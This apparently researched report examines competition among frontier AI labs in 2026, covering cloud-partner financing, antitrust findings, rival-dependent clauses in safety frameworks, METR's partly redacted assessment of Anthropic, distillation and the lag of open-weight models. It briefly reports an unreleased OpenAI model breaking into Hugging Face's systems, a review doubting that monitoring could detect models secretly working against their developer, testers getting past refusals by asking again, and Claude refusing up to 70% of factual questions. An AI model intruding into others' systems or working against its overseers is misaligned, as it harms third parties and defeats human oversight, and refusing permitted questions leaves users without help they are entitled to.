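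Partners can also attach conditions to their money. Google's promise of further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google may defer payment if revenue falls short. If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months because it seemed dangerous, it would lose sales, and Google might then defer its payment.

That threat is weak at the moment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's November purchase used up half of what it had promised, leaving $10 billion. Anthropic already held more than $131 billion and expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales.

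The minimum payments are a bigger problem for a lab that wants to slow down, because they continue even if sales fall. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its cash would cover that amount more than three times over, so it could afford to pause for some months, but not for several years without renegotiating.

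Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for sales. Lichtenberg reports that their marketplaces supplied roughly 44% of Anthropic's income between January and September 2026, up from 11% three years earlier. The marketplaces also let Amazon, Google and Microsoft see Anthropic's prices and contract terms while they sell competing models to many of the same businesses.

Several things limit the partners' power over Anthropic. Anthropic buys from several suppliers and, as Forlini reports, plans to set up its own data centres. Amazon would also hurt itself by putting pressure on Anthropic. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, so halving Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $119 billion, more than the entire ten-year minimum. Zinner adds that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

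### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The deals gave the cloud companies "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees, according to a passage quoted in Investing.com's *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025).

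FTC staff worried that the partnerships could restrict other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and make it costly for a lab to switch cloud providers (MyChesCo, *FTC Staff Report Highlights Risks in Partnerships*). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added that the partnerships could reveal sensitive information. The study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, disagreed with part of the study (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

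Exclusivity now seems to be the smallest of these problems. OpenAI can sell through any cloud, and Anthropic sells Claude on the three largest, according to a funding announcement from GIC, a Singaporean investment fund. But the financial ties have grown much larger. The FTC counted more than $20 billion of investment across all three partnerships, whereas Amazon and Google alone have now put about $51 billion into Anthropic. The minimum payments have probably also made switching harder, because a lab that moves its work elsewhere still has to pay the old supplier.

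Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and it calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weaker evidence than a regulator's finding would be. Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, but she opened the inquiry and so is not a neutral judge of it.

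### Engineers who change sides

Labs hire one another's staff, and Anthropic was founded by a group that left OpenAI. California, where several of the labs have their headquarters, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a lab that sues a rival for hiring its engineers usually has to argue that they took trade secrets.

Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who had left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026. She dismissed a later version on 15 June, as the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Four weeks earlier, Musk had lost his separate suit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

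That later version relied on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything confidential about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again, and called any further attempt "futile". To win such a case, a lab apparently needs evidence of what its rival did or knew, not only suspicion about the employee who left.

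Anthropic's new Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few matters, disappears if the holder joins a competitor. It carries no claim on profits, so a departing engineer loses no money by giving it up. The rule keeps rivals' employees from voting at Anthropic but probably does little to keep anyone from leaving.

Staff who move between labs take with them what they learned from experiments, including failed ones, which should help a lab that is behind catch up. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. But engineers who move also bring safety methods with them, and managers at rival labs who once worked together may trust each other's promises more easily.

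### Do the ties soften the rivalry?

A company that owns part of its rival has less reason to want the rival to fail. If Gemini loses a dollar of profit to Claude, Google recovers only about 13 cents through its stake in Anthropic. In Armstrong's terms, if only profit mattered, the stake would reduce Google's enmity from 1 to about 0.87, which should make Google slightly more careful. The stake doesn't change Anthropic's enmity, because Anthropic owns no part of Google.

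This effect is small, and the partnerships also help more labs stay in the race. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have fallen behind without the cloud companies' money and chips. In most of the race models, danger rises as more labs compete near the frontier.

The contracts also encourage labs to grow. Minimum payments put pressure on a lab to keep increasing its revenue, and it receives more money as it reaches capacity milestones. Suppliers earn more when all the labs buy more, whichever lab wins. AIStockWire counts $248 billion in contracts between Amazon and the labs OpenAI and Anthropic, so a slowdown at both would threaten Amazon's cloud business as well as its investment.

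On balance, the ties probably sharpen the rivalry. They also leave a few suppliers able, in practice, to slow several labs at once by delivering fewer chips. Competition law might stop those suppliers from coordinating the cuts, and they would lose a great deal of money under their present contracts if they made them.

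## Has competition changed how the labs handle safety?

Competition has clearly changed what the leading labs promise in writing and what they will disclose. It is harder to show that competition has made them test less. Nobody can observe how the same lab would behave without rivals, and new laws, the cost of safeguards, or a change of opinion inside a company often explains the same facts equally well.

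### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies now allow themselves to take a careless rival into account when deciding how much protection their own models need.

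Anthropic's exception has grown the most. In 2023 the company promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, and reserved the right to loosen this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing AI development towards an imminent catastrophe. By version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in May 2025, the exception also covered commercial competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. The company would have to acknowledge how large the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

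In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to separate the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. The earlier policy had considered rivals' behavior only in an exception. Anthropic writes of the stricter precautions that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, makes two firm promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can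 make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

That leaves out the situation the industry is most likely to face, in which several labs have similar capabilities and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm rigorously, before using the exception, that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) states in a parenthesis that if similarly capable models are publicly available with few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

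| Company and date of its rules | What it may do if a rival lacks safeguards | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its required safeguards for the capability concerned | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Treat the misuse risk added by its own release as low; accept security that matches other labs' | No duty to announce this or to stay ahead of the rival |
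| Anthropic, July 2026 | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry | It must publish its reasoning; if rivals' risks play a major role in it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve |

OpenAI's conditions look the strictest, but its framework also lets the company take rivals into account without meeting those conditions. Whenever OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments". A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing any change.

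The reasoning behind all these clauses is sound for a single lab. In the worked game, one lab's care barely reduced the risk while its rival kept rushing. But when several labs use the same argument, each can settle near the level of the least careful lab and truthfully say that it added little to the danger. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this only slightly, since even a tiny margin would keep the promise.

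Competition is at least part of the explanation, because the companies give it as their reason. Anthropic attributes its 2026 rewrite to a "collective action problem", and OpenAI says its conditions are meant to avoid a race to the bottom. But Anthropic had also changed its mind about how to write rules. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a convincing argument that a model is safe. Anthropic weakened its promise before competition had forced the company to break it. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful labs pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

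GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, concluded in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not keep. It also feared that other labs would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But Google strengthened its rules in their next version two months later, adding earlier warning thresholds and raising its security standard against insiders and well-funded criminals.

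### Less time for testing

The best-known evidence that labs are rushing their tests is about OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. The newspaper linked this to pressure to release models quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports.

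Some of the drop in testing time may reflect automation rather than less thorough testing. OpenAI had automated many of its tests, and under its revised framework every covered model goes through these, while human experts run slower studies only when the company's safety group asks for them. A computer can run in an afternoon tests that used to take a team weeks, so days of testing in 2025 might have covered as much as weeks did in 2023. But automation saves much less time in finding dangers that show up only when a skilled person spends a long time trying to misuse a model.

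Anthropic also relaxed its schedule in October 2024, raising the longest permitted interval between full assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones, a reason that had little to do with rivals.

Late safety reports are easier to document than rushed testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report for the model about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. A staff shortage could delay a report as easily as competition could. But both companies justified releasing a model without a report by how they classified the model or the release, when a company under no pressure could have delayed the release until the report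 was ready.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the report was right, a reorganisation is weak evidence of less testing unless the number of testers or their authority also fell.

### How outsiders grade the labs

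The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

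The three leading companies also had the best safety grades, which doesn't fit a simple claim that companies get ahead by being careless. But rich companies can afford more safety staff, and companies score higher on the index for publishing documents, which Western labs do more often. OpenAI and Google had each gained a third of a grade since July 2025. The institute had changed some indicators and experts in between, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement, but there was no sign of a collapse.

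Grades of this kind depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. A GovAI researcher who reviewed Google's current rules in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found them better overall than the previous version, but still reliant on internal judgement. Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. An outside grader can mark the company down for these omissions but cannot find out how well the system works.

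### What Anthropic kept from its rivals

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

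METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

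In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out. But it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

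The secrecy matters because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company defines as fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. If the effective scale of Anthropic's models grew 9-fold in an ordinary year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with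 these figures, but it made the twofold threshold look further away than it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, basing this on the progress it expected from future models. Its policy requires an outside review of a risk report that covers a model past that threshold if the public version leaves out important information.

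In October, METR had reviewed another part of the same report, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. Its best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. METR had much less confidence in the safeguards. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence had suggested. Anthropic's secrecy therefore hid a weakness in safety as well as research methods that a competitor might copy.

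Secrecy about research is the change in this period most plainly linked to competition, because Anthropic's stated reason for it concerns its competitors. The company may sincerely believe that helping other labs go faster would be dangerous, but it also profits from keeping its methods to itself, and an outsider cannot tell which motive weighs more. Secrecy leaves the public with less information, along with rival labs that might slow down if they could see what the others were doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

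Anthropic has also narrowed access to its full risk reports inside the company. It used to promise them to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted version. Rapid growth explains this at least as well as competition does, since each new employee with access is another person who could leak the reports.

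### The price of falling behind

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its share prospectus, on 26 October, ten days before METR published its estimate. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to automate AI research, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if no other lab did, but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

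Anthropic's safety policy recommends the company's strictest precautions for AI that can automate research, including security against the best-resourced governments and strong evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic also tells investors that it needs this capability to survive. If the capability arrives before the precautions are ready, the company will have a powerful commercial reason to go ahead without them, and its policy permits that when rivals are close behind.

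Like other warnings in a prospectus, this one partly serves to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. The warning is therefore good evidence of the pressure on Anthropic but much weaker evidence of how it will act.

### When labs held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back advanced models, which companies in an all-out race would not have done. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Claude Mythos. OpenAI has paused training its most capable models. It says the pause hurt its competitive position, according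 to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Anthropic could pause more easily than most companies because it was narrowly ahead when the pause began. Pausing general release also sets a company back less than pausing development. Rivals learn less about a model they cannot buy, and the company can still use it for internal research, where the speed-up that METR measured occurs.

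OpenAI became more cautious after an accident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for computer attacks in its safety framework. In August 2026 it announced new safety practices and a rewrite of the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

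That is a large sum for a company that already spends far more than it earns. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further and argued that labs should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Fear of another accident, of lawsuits or of new laws may have pushed OpenAI in this direction. Competition didn't stop it, which is evidence against the view that a lab under pressure will always choose speed.

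### Testing and copying one another

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual filters switched off. Each company let its main competitor publish the results that August, including criticism of its products. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

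The exchange did little to weaken either company's competitive position, because the models were already on sale and neither company revealed how it had trained them. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude that August for breaking its terms of service, it said it would keep access open for safety tests. The two companies could apparently separate safety work from their rivalry, at least for models they had already released.

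The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that AI companies can adopt good practices from their competitors, and it looks like the race to the top that Amodei hoped for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, that it drew on METR's original proposal for such policies.

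Governments, however, deserve much of the credit for the labs' safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done so, and Google's had come out four days before the summit. Laws in California and the European Union have since made similar documents compulsory for the largest developers, and OpenAI wrote its 2026 document around those two laws.

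## What do open-weight releases change?

In their safety frameworks, the labs mostly assume that they will still control a model after releasing it. A lab that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control and provides its rivals with a model that cost them nothing to develop.

In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on the market by two to eight months, depending on who measures and how. This lag affects how long a leading lab can charge high prices for a new model, and how much time a cautious lab can gain by withholding one.

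### What others can do with the weights

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company still planned to publish the weights within days. After that, any company with enough chips could sell access to K3.

A company that hosts someone else's model has no training costs to recover, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Hosting is already a large business. One host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March.

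Open models are often much cheaper, though the saving depends on the comparison. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models carry out long simulated cyberattacks. At list prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task.

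Anyone with the weights can also study the model's internals, retrain it for a particular job or remove its trained refusals. A licence may forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the offender and sue.

A rival can run and adapt an open-weight model without knowing how to train it from scratch. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

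Running the largest models also takes a lot of equipment. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Companies, universities and governments can manage that, but very few individuals can. Smaller models later bring similar abilities to ordinary computers. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

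### How far behind are they?

Besides the two government institutes, the research group Epoch AI has measured the lag in general ability, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports the group's separate estimate for computer security. The newest figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka, who measured the lag on 3 December.

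| Measured by | Date | Open model | Lag | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Five fields, with some non-public tests |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months on average | Index of many benchmarks |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Computer security index |
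| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Index of many benchmarks |

Raschka's method is the simplest. He takes an open model's score, finds the day when a closed model on the market first reached it, and counts the days between. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days.

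Open models' lag grows by a day each day, then drops when a better open model comes out, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, so there doesn't seem to be a steady trend.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is lenient, and requiring the open model's main score to be higher would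 raise the average lag from four months to six.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. V4 Pro is about two months behind the leaders on DeepSeek's own results and eight months behind on CAISI's. On competition mathematics, V4 Pro was within three or four percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, it solved 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%, and on CAISI's private programming test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

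CAISI combines these different tests by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)) and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task. A lag of eight months can thus mean a large difference on hard tasks. If GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time.

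Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has few such networks and treats this result as weaker evidence.

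Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. That length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models, it has doubled every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the trends are fitted to a small number of models and could easily break.

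Open models trail closed ones by three or four months, as a reasonable estimate, on everyday work, where both do well. On long or unfamiliar tasks, the gap is probably closer to six to eight months. These figures compare open models with closed models that people can buy, and the labs have stronger ones they have not released.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a model and must recover the money before an open-weight model matches it. If that takes twelve months, the lab needs to earn $250 million a month beyond the cost of running the model. If it takes six months, the lab needs $500 million a month, and if it takes three, $1 billion.

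Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, so the company could perhaps manage even the last figure, but a lab with a tenth of that revenue could not. A short lag may therefore reduce the number of companies that can afford to develop closed frontier models, while giving many more companies a model to use.

Cloutier and colleagues report a growing fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading labs' profit margins. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic rich, which DeepSeek's R1 could not do in 2025. Even if an open model matched the leading labs' models, the labs would keep some sales, because some customers would pay for reliability or wouldn't bother to switch.

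### Why companies give models away

A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing its model's weights. Many customers who want the best model will buy the leader's anyway, and free weights attract developers who might never have tried the follower's product. Krywko describes how Moonshot can spread its model well beyond its own computers by letting other companies run it. Moonshot still kept a short head start by selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights.

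Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own interface, according to Epoch AI's data. A free smaller model can bring in developers who later pay for the larger one.

OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. Epoch AI scores the open model at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, a 9-point gap, compared with an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026. The free model was about as good as o3-mini, which OpenAI had been selling since January, so it could attract developers without taking many customers from GPT-5.

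Meta had a different reason to publish. It earns its money from advertising, so giving Llama away lost it few sales and put pressure on companies that sold access to their models. Llama 2 came out with open weights in July 2023, about 13 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which was under 3 points behind the best model at the time, but did not publish its weights. Meta may have withheld them partly because it now had a valuable model to sell, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it published the weights of Llama 3.1, which was also close to the frontier.

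Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Raschka found it to be the best American open model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can profit when customers rent its cloud computers to run Ergo, though it may lose a little through its stake in Anthropic if they stop using Claude.

Governments have their own reasons to support open-weight releases. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code so that the country would not have to rent the technology from abroad. The US government wants American open models to be widely used, partly because the alternatives are Chinese.

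### How much of the catching up is copying?

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions and tasks to a stronger model, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but the American labs' terms of use forbid customers from using it to build a competitor.

On 8 September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.ai) of industrial-scale distillation. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, hid where requests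 came from by using networks of resellers known as "transfer stations", and used software that switched to another route when a lab blocked one.

According to Just Security, an online legal journal, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations in early 2026. According to PC Gamer, a White House memo in April accused mainly Chinese organisations of the same thing, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

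China rejected the September accusation too, as the Associated Press (2026) reported the next day. The embassy had earlier said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", in a statement quoted by TechRadar. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials have also defended distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate. The dispute is about using it covertly, against the owner's terms, to build a rival product.

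People also disagree about how much distillation helped. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, as calling it "part of the reason" for the Chinese companies' rapid progress. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

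The smaller claim seems more likely. A few billion tokens is very little compared with the trillions that a developer uses in the first stage of training, so copied answers probably help most in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the training compute. This result is consistent with copying, but also with better training methods, and Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

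There will be better evidence if the American labs block distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, argued that distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the lag should lengthen. It was still about three months in early December by Raschka's measure.

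### The safety dispute

The main argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models is that a mistake can't be undone. A closed lab that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can add a filter or withdraw the model. After an open release, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

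In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers showed that an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The browser's makers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from such fixes and wrote attacks that required a user only to click on a link. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

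Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He has a good point about hospitals, which often run old software, but a large technology company with a capable security team may gain as much from an open model as its attackers do.

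Openness has other benefits that do not depend on the balance between attack and defence. AISI needs access to weights for some of its own safety research. A bank or a hospital can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are strong arguments for open models in general but weaker arguments for releasing the most dangerous models, since a model small enough for a phone, for example, is unlikely to find new flaws in a browser.

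Supporters also fear that a few companies will decide who may use the best AI. Open weights reduce that power, as long as someone keeps publishing the weights of good models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes nearly the opposite view. He wrote in July 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI would lose a lot of money in such a world, but he could still be right about the danger.

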